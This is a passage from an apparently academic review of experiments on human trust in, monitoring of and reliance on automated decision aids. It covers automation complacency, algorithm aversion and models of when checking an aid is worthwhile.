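Manzey and colleagues had expected two feedback loops. In one, each correct diagnosis raises trust, people check a little less, nothing bad happens and so they check less still. In the other, which they expected to be much stronger, a failure lowers trust and prompts more checking. The trust ratings fit this account well, but the behaviour fits only the part about failures. Students who saw only correct diagnoses trusted the aid more and more, yet their checking did not decline significantly from block to block. They were also no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five, and if anything were less likely to, with three errors compared with six. Two hours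 may be too short for this kind of carelessness to develop, since Manzey and colleagues note that such effects usually build up over months and years.

### What the comparison with a warning can show

All the students in these experiments were warned that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and some later saw it fail as well. The experiments therefore measure what seeing a failure adds to a warning. They had no group that received neither, so they can't show that the warning was useless. It may have worked quite well, since students who received only the warning still made 92 per cent of the necessary checks. The warning was also general, and other researchers have tried more specific briefings.

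Students who had been warned could still make many errors. In the first of the 2012 experiments, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. All 42 had been told that they must check the aid's diagnoses. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. The fault wasn't a hard one, since 13 of the 14 students without the aid identified it correctly. Whether the aid only gave a diagnosis or also dealt with the fault made no significant difference.

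The share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20 to about 75 per cent across the Berlin experiments. Differences in the faults and in how the researchers selected and trained the students may explain some of this variation. The variation is a reason not to treat the 20.5 per cent in the table as a general estimate of how often warned people are misled. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Manzey's 2010 review with Parasuraman, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The larger experiment's results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because two students who had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis still followed the next wrong one.

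In the gauge experiments, people with a steady aid caught about a third of its failures, so most of them must have seen it fail several times. They still neglected the gauges. If seeing one failure were enough to make people check, they should have become vigilant within the first half-hour.

A defender of the Berlin view could reply that the failures in the gauge experiments had no consequences. Someone who noticed a shifted pointer only had to press a key. On the simulated spacecraft, a student who accepted a wrong diagnosis faced a red alarm and had to control a subsystem by hand. That may well be the important difference, and it would mean that a failure has to cause people at least some trouble, and that seeing it is not enough. However, every failure in the Berlin experiments had consequences for the person who met it, so these experiments can't test the reply.

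### Looking but not seeing

Some people follow wrong advice even after checking it. In the first of the 2012 experiments, 18 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to discover that it was wrong. Bahner and colleagues had also found this, in about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis.

The time students spent on each reading suggests that those who followed the wrong diagnosis had missed the conflict, rather than noticing it and deciding to believe the aid anyway. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who followed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues concluded that the students who followed it had probably opened the readings out of habit, as the training had taught them, without taking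 in what the readings meant. They call this "looking but not seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something directly in front of them.

To test this directly, the researchers in the larger experiment stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. They asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to one another. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings.

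Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the flow of nitrogen was normal when it was much too low. The flow would have been normal if the aid's diagnosis had been right. They may have paid no attention to the reading and later filled the gap in their memory with what the diagnosis implied. But they may also have looked at it with some care and misread it because they expected it to be normal, as people do when they proofread their own writing. Or they may have read it correctly and misremembered it a moment later, after they had made up their minds. The questionnaire can't show which of these happened, and four people are too few to settle much.

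Other experiments make it more plausible that people sometimes look at a display without taking in what it shows. People missed failures even when Duley and colleagues superimposed the gauges on the tracking display. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), whose work Manzey and colleagues discuss, found that airline pilots in a simulator looked at the autopilot's mode indicator but still made errors about the mode.

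This seriously complicates the Berlin group's measure. The verification score counts a reading as checked once a person has clicked on it, so someone who opens every window without thinking scores 100 per cent. The students who had met an early failure opened more of the necessary readings, but their scores can't show whether they also read them more attentively. The two groups did not differ significantly in the time they took to verify a diagnosis, which gives no sign that they did. If an employer responded to a failure by requiring staff to open every reading before confirming a diagnosis, verification scores would be excellent, but staff might still approve diagnoses that the readings on their screens contradicted.

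## The view that trust follows outcomes and failures weigh more

A failure can change what people think of an aid as well as how they check it. In the Berlin experiments, students' trust dropped after a wrong diagnosis and recovered slowly over many correct ones. Researchers who study trust think that people learn what an aid is worth from its results. On this view, each result changes people's trust, and a failure changes it more than a success does, even if they have no fixed idea of the aid and no memorable first failure.

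The claim that failures weigh more could mean only that trust falls further after a failure than it rises after a success, which is easy to observe. It could also mean that people give failures more weight than they deserve, which would be a bias. Trust can fall quickly and recover slowly even in someone without this bias.

### Trust in a simulated plant

In 1992 Lee and Moray reported an experiment on how operators' trust changes while they run a simulated pasteurisation plant whose controls they can leave on automatic or take over by hand. The plant made orange juice, and participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023).

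Lee and Moray first fitted a regression, which related trust to whether a fault had occurred and to how efficiently the plant turned input into output. The regression had no memory. If the plant was running well again on the next trial, it predicted that trust would be back to normal at once. They therefore fitted a second equation, which they called a "trust transfer function":

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

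T(t) is trust on trial t, P is the plant's performance and F is the occurrence of a fault. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and a(t) is random noise. The φ terms determine how much carries over from the previous trial, and φ₁ is the share of that trial's trust that persists.

An example with invented numbers shows how the equation works. Trust has settled at 8, a fault lowers it by 2 points (A₂ = −2), φ₁ is 0.6, φ₃ is zero, and performance stays the same. One fault immediately lowers trust to 6. If no other fault occurs, trust then recovers in smaller and smaller steps, to 6.8, 7.3 and 7.6 on the next three trials.

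The equation has a term for faults but none for successes. A trial without a fault adds no trust and only lets the effect of the last fault fade. The equation can therefore describe a slow recovery, but it can't show whether people give a failure more weight than a success. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also object that the equation doesn't explain why trust should be a simple sum of these terms.

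Trust in the experiment didn't always fall as faults accumulated. According to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Lee and Moray found that trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered even if the fault continued. Perhaps the operators learned to work around the fault. In the equation, this would appear as better performance, which raises trust.

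Trust alone doesn't determine whether people use an aid. A driver who has only moderate trust in her car's parking assistant may still use it if she parks badly herself. In his 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee found that operators' choices between automatic and manual control depended on both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual skill. A model that combined these with each person's general bias for or against automation accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. In a later model by Gao and Lee, an operator's preference for the automation is trust minus self-confidence, so a failure matters most to people whose trust and self-confidence are nearly equal.

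### Constant and variable errors in a pump

In 1996, Muir and Moray published the best-known experiments on how different kinds of error affect trust. They used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, in which milk flowed from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that was too cool went back to the vat, and milk that was too hot burned and was wasted. The operator tried to pasteurise as much milk as possible, and could set the pump by hand or leave it on automatic.

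The pump could have a control error (pumping at a different rate from the one requested), a display error (showing a different rate from the real one), or both. Each kind of error could be absent, constant or variable, which gave nine versions of the plant. A kitchen scale that always shows 10 grams too much has a constant error, which its owner can subtract. She couldn't do this if the error changed each time.

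As Jieun Lee reports in a comparison with her own results, the six male engineering students in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) trusted the pump most when it did exactly what they asked, less when its control had a constant error and least when the error was variable. Trust in the display followed the same order. Trust also grew with use if the pump had no error or a constant one, but not if the error was variable. According to the 1996 paper's abstract, any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

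This result concerns trust, whereas the 1993 result concerns detection, and the two also differ in what "variable" means. In the gauge experiments, the aid's reliability changed between blocks, while in the pump experiments, the size of an error changed as the pump ran. A pump with a variable error might be wrong all the time, and its reliability would then be constant at zero.

Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment twice in Japan. The first replication had twelve male students, but she excluded the data from three who crashed the plant. Trust averaged 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when it had a variable error. The second replication had twelve engineering students, half of them women, and two crashed the plant. Participants again trusted the pump significantly less when the display had a variable error. Averaging the results for the different versions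 of the plant gives about 84 for the accurate display and 75 for the variable error, although the thesis's text gives 88 and 84.

Neither replication found a significant effect of the pump's control errors on overall trust. This may be because of the size of the errors. The constant error was 10 per cent, while the variable control error was random with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, so it was usually much smaller. Operators in the first replication also scored lower with the constant control error, averaging 91 compared with 95 for the variable one. Someone who trusted the two pumps equally may have been weighing a large predictable error against a small unpredictable one. Some operators may also have had trouble telling the errors apart. Nine of the twelve students in the first replication noticed errors but couldn't say how the control and display errors differed.

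FORRT's online atlas of replications lists a 2021 publication by Lee and colleagues as a failed replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*. That label is too harsh for the finding about errors, because the effect of variable display errors did replicate in the thesis. The clearest failure there concerned a different claim, about whether faith, dependability or predictability best predicts overall trust at each stage. Still, all three experiments were very small, and the full ranking of exact, constant and variable control is based on six people.

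### A model that counts successes and failures

A simple model shows how trust could follow results. Let s be a person's count of an aid's successes and f her count of its failures. Then

trust = s / (s + f)

Someone who has counted nine successes and one failure has a trust of 0.90. If the aid fails again, trust falls to 9/11, or about 0.82. If it succeeds instead, trust rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. The failure lowers trust by 0.08 and the success raises it by 0.01, though each adds one to a count. After the failure, it takes nine more successes to bring trust back to 0.90 (18/20).

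This person is treating the evidence evenly. Her trust is high, so it has a long way to fall and little room to rise.

Now suppose that the new failure counts double. Trust falls to 9/12, or 0.75, and she needs 18 further successes to restore it, since 27/30 is 0.90. In general, if a failure counts w times as much as a success and trust starts at p, then

successes needed = w × p / (1 − p)

| Trust before the failure | Successes needed with equal weights | Successes needed if the failure counts double |
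|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 198 |

The better an aid seems, the longer trust takes to recover from a failure, even in an unbiased person, so slow recovery alone doesn't prove a bias against failures. Manzey and colleagues estimated that about 20 correct diagnoses made up for one wrong one. The model predicts the same ratio for an unbiased student who expected the aid to be right about 95 per cent of the time. That would have been a sensible expectation, since the students had been told that the aid was highly reliable. But they rated trust on a ten-point scale and not as a percentage, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they were biased.

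In this model an old success counts as much as a recent one, which is probably unrealistic. Gao and Lee's model gives more weight to recent results. In simplified form, trust after each result is

new trust = (1 − k) × old trust + k × latest evidence

where k is a number between 0 and 1. If the evidence is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, and k is 0.1, a failure lowers trust from 0.90 to 0.81, while a success raises it from 0.90 to 0.91. The failure again has nine times the effect, and again k is the same for both. Recovery is faster than in the counting model, at about six successes, because old results fade.

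Both models assume that people recognise a failure when it happens. If people don't notice a failure, as with many in the gauge experiments, they may well count it as a success.

### Do people really give failures extra weight?

To show that people weigh failures more than successes, an experimenter has to find that trust falls by more than equal weighting would predict. The simplest test would use an aid that is right about half the time. When trust is near 0.50, a success and a failure should change an unbiased person's trust by the same amount, so any difference would suggest unequal weights. Researchers have mostly studied more reliable aids, for which even an unbiased person's trust would fall much more after a failure than it would rise after a success.

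Some models give successes and failures separate, unequal weights. Guo and Yang (2021) used one, very close to the counting model, to predict the trust ratings of 39 people who worked with simulated drones. Its predictions were close to the ratings, which is evidence that unequal weights are compatible with how trust changes. Showing that they are necessary would require comparing the model with a version that has equal weights.

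People's estimates of how often an aid is right provide better evidence. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave participants a simulated warehouse task and an aid that was always 75 per cent reliable. They told some participants that the aid was 60 per cent reliable, others 75 and others 90. Those told 60 or 75 per cent underestimated its reliability, while those told 90 per cent were more accurate.

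The people who had heard 75 per cent had been told the truth and then experienced it, so if they had given successes and failures equal weight, their estimate should have stayed at about 75 per cent. Counting every failure twice would have made the aid look 60 per cent reliable. If people generally combine what they have heard with a count of their own that gives failures too much weight, this would also explain why the group given the exaggerated figure came closest to the truth, because its two errors cancelled out. Other explanations are possible. For example, failures may be easier to remember when someone asks for an estimate, though in practice that also gives them more weight.

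However, trust sometimes recovers completely, as it did in several driving studies that Jieun Lee cites. In one of them, by Kraus and colleagues (2019), drivers used a partly automated car that rarely had to prompt them to take over. A prompt lowered their trust only immediately afterwards, and their trust otherwise kept rising. It is unclear how well this compares with a faulty plant, because a car that prompts the driver in good time has arguably worked as intended.

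The size of an error also matters. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, summarise earlier plant experiments as showing that small errors can greatly reduce trust, and that as errors get larger, each further increase in size reduces trust by less. A count of failures ignores size, while a model in which trust falls in proportion to the damage would wrongly predict almost no reaction to harmless errors. People may be treating a small error as a sign of other problems, as a restaurant customer who finds a dirty fork might wonder about the kitchen.

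### Expecting a perfect machine

Before using automation, many people seem to expect it to be flawless, an expectation researchers call the "perfect automation" schema. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this schema may be why errors so strongly affect people's estimates of an aid's reliability and make them less willing to use it.

In the counting model, this expectation hardly changes how much one failure lowers trust. For someone who starts with ten successes and no failures, one failure lowers trust from 1.00 to 0.91. For someone who starts with nine successes and one failure, another failure lowers it by about the same amount, from 0.90 to 0.82. The expectation can magnify a first error only if it is a belief about what kind of machine the aid is.

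Suppose a user of a translation program thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it never makes mistakes and a 10 per cent chance that it gets only 60 per cent of sentences right. On average, she expects it to get 96 per cent right. If it then makes a mistake, she can rule out the first possibility, and her expectation drops to 60 per cent. It stays there however many correct sentences follow, unless it occurs to her that the program's accuracy might be somewhere between 60 and 100 per cent.

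A second user thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the program is good, getting 95 per cent of sentences right, and a 10 per cent chance that it is the same poor one. She therefore expects it to get about 92 per cent of sentences right. A mistake is eight times as likely from the poor program as from the good one, so after one mistake she puts the chance that it is good at 53 per cent, and her expectation drops to about 79 per cent. Five correct sentences bring it back to about 92 per cent.

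Both users reason correctly from what they believed beforehand, and neither gives the mistake extra weight. The first user's trust collapses because she never considered that a good program could still make mistakes. If the schema works like this, people would react particularly strongly to the first error and much less to later ones. In the largest Berlin experiment, a second wrong diagnosis lowered trust less than the first, although the students' trust was already lower by then and had less room to fall.

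Some evidence suggests that high expectations make failures more damaging. Balfe and colleagues cite a study in which trust fell most after a failure among people who expected the most of automation and were most inclined to trust it. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar result from Pop and colleagues, who found that people with high expectations were more sensitive to changes in an aid's reliability in a simulated X-ray task. Both results would also follow from the counting model, in which people with high trust have more of it to lose. The warehouse experiment fits less well, because the people who had heard that the aid was 90 per cent reliable should have been the most disappointed but didn't end up with the lowest estimates. However, hearing that figure may have prepared them for some mistakes.

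### Errors that lead people to reject a good aid

If people overreact to failures, they may stop using an aid that would have helped them. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) studied this with students who looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, helped by an automated aid that indicated whether it had detected one. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation also raised trust in aids that didn't warrant it, so it didn't help the students judge which aids to trust.

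Trust can depend as much on which mistakes an aid makes as on how many it makes. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) also had people look for targets with an aid. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. People whose aid had missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, so they performed worse overall. A second experiment found similar results for both misses and false alarms.

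It is often reasonable to take a mistake on an easy task more seriously, because a person's failure at an easy task usually predicts failure at a harder one of the same kind. A student who gets 7 × 8 wrong, for example, will probably struggle with long division. This is less certain with machines, because what is easy for a person may not be easy for a machine. In the first experiment the inference was wrong, because the aid that missed easy targets didn't miss difficult ones, and people rejected its advice on the difficult targets, where they needed it most.

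The best-known evidence of this kind comes from five forecasting experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). Participants chose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster (sometimes themselves). The tasks included using business students' applications to predict how well they had done, and ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Before choosing, participants watched the algorithm, the human, both or neither make forecasts. Their pay then depended on how accurate their chosen forecaster's later forecasts were.

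People who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, and therefore its errors, had less confidence in it and chose it less often than people who hadn't. Dietvorst and colleagues called this "algorithm aversion". They also found that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake. That difference alone could be another case of trust dropping more because it started higher. But participants who had seen the algorithm outperform the human were also less likely to choose it, which can't be explained if people weigh successes and failures equally.

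This is probably the best evidence that people hold a machine's errors against it more than they should. However, the participants may have chosen the human for a reason unrelated to how they weighed past errors. They might have thought that a person can learn from a mistake, while a fixed formula will keep making it. That belief would justify choosing the human if the human could be expected to catch up with the formula, which was unlikely in these tasks.

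Later experiments have supported only part of the finding. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found no general preference for human advice over automated advice, but after bad advice, people reduced their use of automated advice more than their use of human advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm. These results are compatible if people start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see one fail, as they would if they expected machines to be perfect. The name "algorithm aversion" is misleading because it suggests a general dislike.

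### From trust to watching

None of these experiments on under-use shows that people who distrust an aid are better at noticing its next failure. The plant experiments come closer, since *Trust in automation. Part II* and John Lee's dissertation both report that operators monitored the automation more when they trusted it less.

People may trust an aid less when its performance varies, and so watch it more and catch more of its failures. This would connect the results on trust with those on detection, but no single experiment among these tested the whole sequence, and the last step is doubtful. According to Zhang and colleagues, Merritt and colleagues found no evidence that people who adjusted their trust and estimates as an aid's reliability changed were better at identifying its failures.

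The gauge experiments are also hard to reconcile with this view. If trust followed outcomes and monitoring followed trust, people with the steadily poor aid should have caught a larger share of its failures than people with the steadily good one, but there was no significant difference. People may have overrated the poor aid because they overlooked most of its failures, but then trust can't explain why they first overlooked them. Something else, such as the other two tasks, must have kept them from looking.

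A system's results may also matter less to people who know it well. Balfe and colleagues observed experienced railway signallers in four British control centres for 90 minutes and compared their behaviour with their answers to a trust questionnaire. The signallers supervised software that sets routes for trains and decides which late train goes first. In laboratory studies, trust depends mostly on an aid's reliability and competence, but here the strongest factor was the signallers' understanding of the software.

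A student who has run a simulated plant for a few hours has little except results by which to judge its automation. Signallers have years of experience. They rarely switch the software off entirely, and more often step in briefly to force or prevent a particular decision. A signaller who knows the software will hold a late train at a junction can set the route herself before it does, without treating its choice as a failure or trusting it less afterwards.

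## The view that checking rarely can be the right policy

An experienced signaller who leaves the software alone for most of a shift may be neglecting it, or she may know that she seldom needs to intervene. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this problem for all research on complacency. They argued that a person with several jobs should check a reliable aid only occasionally. Even if she divides her attention as well as possible, she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the aid fails, so missing a failure doesn't show that she was complacent.

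In a passage quoted by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, Moray and Inagaki wrote that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They thought this undesirable because the real problem may be a badly designed system.

### Complacent, eutactic and sceptical monitoring

On this view, complacency means checking too rarely, so nobody can call a person complacent without first saying how often that person should check. In a 2003 paper, Moray called people complacent if they check less often than the best rate, sceptical if they check more often, and "eutactic" if they get it about right.

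Suppose a soup needs stirring every five minutes while the cook prepares other dishes. A cook who stirs it every five minutes is eutactic. One who stirs it every twenty minutes is complacent, and one who stirs it every thirty seconds is sceptical and burns his onions because he keeps leaving them. The soup may still boil over between a eutactic cook's checks, and it may turn out fine for a complacent cook.

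Moray and Inagaki based the best checking rate on the sampling theorem, a result from communications engineering. If the fastest movement in a signal repeats W times a second, an observer needs about 2W samples a second to reconstruct the whole signal. So if a needle swings back and forth at most once every 20 seconds, an observer needs to look at it about every 10 seconds. An experimenter can calculate this rate regardless of whether anyone missed anything.

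However, the theorem only gives how often a person must look at the needle to follow all its movements. It doesn't account for what else she could do with the time or how much knowing the needle's position matters. The temperature in a hold full of bricks would get as many looks as the oil pressure in an engine if both changed equally fast. The rate also stays the same whether the aid monitoring the needle fails every hour or never. This is odd, because Moray and Inagaki began by claiming that a reliable aid should be checked less often.

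Some arithmetic on the gauge experiments shows why a detection score can't settle the matter either. Each missed fault stayed on the display for ten seconds. If someone looks at the gauges every T seconds, where T is at least ten, and recognises every fault she sees, then

share of failures caught = 10 / T

Someone who looks every 12 seconds catches about 83 per cent of failures, and someone who looks every 30 seconds catches about 33 per cent. These rates are close to the averages for the alternating and steady aids, respectively. People don't look at such regular intervals, and one glance at a wavering pointer may not be enough to spot a failure. Even if these intervals were exactly right, we wouldn't know whether 30 seconds was too long.

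### What a check is worth

A better standard weighs the cost of a check against what it can save. Let p be the chance that the aid is wrong, c the cost of checking, d the chance that a check catches the error, and L the loss if the error gets through. On average a check saves p × d × L, and it is worth making if that is more than c. In other words,

check when p > c / (dL)

Suppose a bookkeeper needs one minute to check a list of invoices that her program has approved. She catches 80 per cent of the errors when she checks, and an error that gets through takes 40 minutes to fix. With c = 1, d = 0.8 and L = 40, the threshold is 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

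If the program gets one list in 100 wrong, checking 100 lists takes her 100 minutes and saves 32 on average. She should leave them unchecked, even though about one error per 100 lists will then get through. If it gets ten in 100 wrong, checking still takes 100 minutes but saves 320, so she should check them all. Checking every list from the better program wastes 68 minutes per 100 lists, and checking none from the worse one wastes 220.

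The threshold depends heavily on how serious an error would be. If an error would lose the bookkeeper 4,000 minutes, she should check whenever the chance of one is above about 0.03 per cent. High reliability is therefore not enough to justify checking rarely. The take-off warning system on the Northwest jet at Detroit may well have been very reliable, but a checklist takes little time and the loss was enormous.

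Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how carefully it is done. Some of the Berlin students opened every reading they needed without taking in what the readings showed. If the bookkeeper checks that inattentively and finds only 10 per cent of errors, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. With the program that is wrong one time in ten, only a careful check is worth her minute. An employer who demands more checks than staff can make attentively may be paying for careless ones.

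So far p has been the same for every case, but an aid that reports its confidence lets people check selectively. Suppose the program is confident about 80 of every 100 lists and gets 1 per cent of those wrong, but gets 21 per cent of the other 20 wrong, making it 95 per cent reliable overall. Checking all 100 lists takes 100 minutes and saves 160, a net gain of 60 minutes. Checking only the 20 uncertain ones takes 20 minutes and saves about 134, a net gain of about 114.

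Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar conclusion from an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. The best policy they found lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and passes the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Their participants put in less effort when the AI was confident. The cost rule recommends this if the AI's confidence is justified, though someone might call it complacency.

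A serious gap in the rule is that people don't know p and find it out partly by checking. Suppose the bookkeeper sensibly stops checking the better program, and a software update then makes it wrong one time in ten. She would have no sign that she should start checking again. If she had kept checking one list in 20, which takes five minutes per 100 lists, she would on average have found an error after about 250 lists. Some checks are therefore worth making for what they reveal about the aid, even when p is below the threshold. Users of the gauges were in a similar position, since they got no feedback about the failures they missed.

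### Was it reasonable to neglect the gauges?

The instructions in the original gauge experiment support Moray's view. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the pumps, and to respond to any malfunction the aid missed. But they didn't say how much worse tracking could get for the sake of catching another fault, and a missed fault had no visible consequences. A participant who glanced at the gauges twice a minute could reasonably think she was doing what the researchers had asked.

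The tasks also competed for attention. In the companion experiment on handing tasks back and forth, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people tracked more accurately when the computer handled the gauges or the fuel, and responded faster to gauge faults when it handled one of the other tasks.

On the other hand, people with the alternating aid caught many more failures with no measured loss on the joystick or the pumps, which is hard to explain if the two groups simply chose different trade-offs. If checking the gauges more often really had no downside, then under the cost rule people should do it however rarely the aid fails, as long as catching a failure has some value.

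Watching the gauges may still have caused a loss that the experiments didn't detect, though. In the companion experiment, scores for managing the fuel varied so much from person to person that an apparent benefit of automation was not statistically significant. With only 12 people on each side of the comparison, the same measure could easily have missed a modest loss from watching the gauges. The researchers also averaged tracking errors over ten minutes, which could hide brief lapses, and neither score measures how tiring it is to keep looking.

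Practice makes it somewhat easier to believe that closer monitoring didn't hurt performance on the other tasks. In the companion experiment, the benefit of automating a task generally shrank over the session, so the tasks probably competed less for attention as people got used to them. The gap between the steady and alternating aids was largest in the later blocks, when people may have had attention to spare. Moray's objection is therefore a good reason not to infer complacency from the detection scores alone, but it doesn't explain the difference between the groups very well.

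### Comparing people's looking with an optimum

Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, used eye movements to test Moray's objection more directly, because detection scores don't show where people looked. They had repeated the gauge experiment with 24 people and the same reliability schedules, while an infrared eye tracker recorded each person's gaze 30 times a second. They told participants that the three tasks were equally important, so an instruction to favour the joystick is a less likely explanation of their results.

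People with the steadily good aid again caught the smallest share of failures, and they looked at the gauges less than the others. But people with the steadily poor aid did better, unlike in the original experiment. This fits the cost rule, since people should check the gauges more often when the aid fails seven times in ten minutes than when it fails twice.

To judge whether people looked often enough, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated an ideal division of attention. They assumed that each look lasts one second and takes in one task's window. If x, y and z are the looks per second at the gauges, the tracking window and the fuel window, then

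x + y + z ≤ 1

total cost = C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z)

Each cost runs from 1 for someone who never looks to 0 for someone who always looks. The cost for the gauges is the share of the aid's failures that the person misses, and the cost for the other tasks is the share of time that the aircraft or the fuel is outside its limits. Bagheri and Jamieson estimated the cost curves in pilot tests in which people looked at a window to the beat of a metronome.

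The total cost was lowest for someone who looked at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the tracking window every 1.5 seconds and the fuel window every 8.5 seconds. These intervals were almost the same for the good aid and the poor one. At face value, this contradicts Moray and Inagaki, because people would need to check the reliable aid about as often as the poor one.

However, the result depends on measuring harm as the share of failures missed, so that missing both failures in a good block counts as much as missing all seven in a bad one. If every missed failure did the same harm, it would make sense to check the good aid less often. Someone who looks every 4.3 seconds looks about 140 times in a ten-minute block, which is 20 looks for each failure of the poor aid and 70 for each failure of the good one. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledge that their model includes the downside of "looking for nothing"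 only indirectly, as the risk of missing something in another window. They suggest that finding a failure rewards a person for looking, and that people with the good aid may get too few rewards to keep looking.

The optimum is also approximate. It assumes that people check the fuel at regular intervals, although a sensible person checks more often when a tank is close to its limit, and that they never look away from the screen to find a key. Bagheri and Jamieson treat it as a reference point rather than a target.

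By this standard, people with the steadily good aid watched the gauges too little, while people with the alternating aid did not differ significantly from the optimum. As in the original experiment, the groups did about equally well on the other two tasks, so a second experiment found no evidence that watching the gauges hurt performance elsewhere. According to the model, someone looking at the ideal rate would catch almost all the malfunctions without any aid, and Bagheri and Jamieson question whether the task needed automating at all. For a pilot or plant operator with far more to watch, frequent checking might interfere with other tasks, and the case for checking rarely would then be stronger than it was in this simulation.

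Over the first three blocks, the group with the steadily good aid looked less and less efficiently. It then improved, and by the eighth block it was comparable with the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson take this as evidence against complacency, which is supposed to grow as people get used to a reliable aid. It is evidence against complacency developing that way, but if complacency simply means looking too little, as Moray proposed, the group was complacent for about the first hour and then became less so.

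Their detection scores stayed low even after their looking had caught up. This could be chance, since each schedule had only about six people. It could also be another case of looking without seeing. If so, an eye tracker can overestimate monitoring, just as a count of mouse clicks can.

### Scoring the checks instead of the outcome

The Berlin group's verification score partly answers Moray's objection, because it doesn't depend on whether the aid's diagnosis was right. But a student gets full marks only by confirming a diagnosis beyond doubt, which is often not worth the effort. Suppose a diagnosis has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and two readings that agree with it reduce this to 1 per cent. If each reading takes one minute and an error wastes 40, the two readings take two minutes and save 3.6 on average. A third reading would take another minute and save at most 0.4 on average.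 A student who skips it makes the better decision but scores 67 per cent, instead of the 100 per cent given for opening all three.

The researchers had told the students to cross-check every diagnosis, so a low score shows that they fell short of a stated standard. Judging whether that standard was worth meeting requires putting a value on the students' time and on the damage from a wrong repair.

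### Less reliance and better reliance

People who check a reliable aid more often don't necessarily follow it less, because most of their checks confirm that it was right. Many researchers measure reliance as the share of recommendations that people follow. If this share falls after people see a failure, that doesn't necessarily mean they have become more careful.

Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong. For simplicity, assume that people who reject a wrong recommendation always find the right answer, and that people who reject a right one always answer wrongly. The table shows one person before she sees the aid fail and two ways she might change afterwards.

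| | Right advice followed (of 90) | Wrong advice rejected (of 10) | Total advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 88 | 2 | 96 | 90 |
| Afterwards, if she becomes generally distrustful | 78 | 2 | 86 | 80 |
| Afterwards, if she becomes more discerning | 85 | 9 | 86 | 94 |

Her reliance falls by ten recommendations either way, but she makes ten more mistakes than before if she is generally distrustful and four fewer if she is discerning. Counting only the wrong advice that people follow has the opposite weakness, because someone who ignores the aid completely gets a perfect score but only ten decisions right.

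This matters for studies of calibration, which is how closely people's trust in an aid, or their reliance on it, matches its actual reliability. Someone who follows a 90 per cent reliable aid in 90 cases out of 100 may look perfectly calibrated even if she follows all ten wrong recommendations and rejects ten right ones. In that case, she would do better to follow the aid every time.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, criticise how researchers measure calibrated trust. Researchers typically change how trustworthy an aid is and then measure how much people rely on it, although trust and reliance are different. Benk and Sokol object that this method treats a decision as a series of separate recommendations to accept or reject. The method also requires that someone know which recommendations were correct and that the person's goals and options stay the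 same.

They give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in fog with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. That path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. By the usual measure, she relied on the tool appropriately because its recommendation was correct. But whether she decided well depends on whether distance was the right thing to ask about and whether she should have waited or turned back.

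One reply is that researchers only need to define reliance more carefully, as Guo and colleagues (2024) do with statistical decision theory, which compares people's decisions with the best ones available. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once someone has settled the options and the value of each outcome. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and the laboratory tasks were mostly of that kind, since a pointer has either shifted or it hasn't. Their criticism therefore does little to weaken the findings of the gauge and spacecraft experiments. It weakens the cost rule more outside the laboratory, because p and L have no clear values when nobody can say what a correct answer would be.

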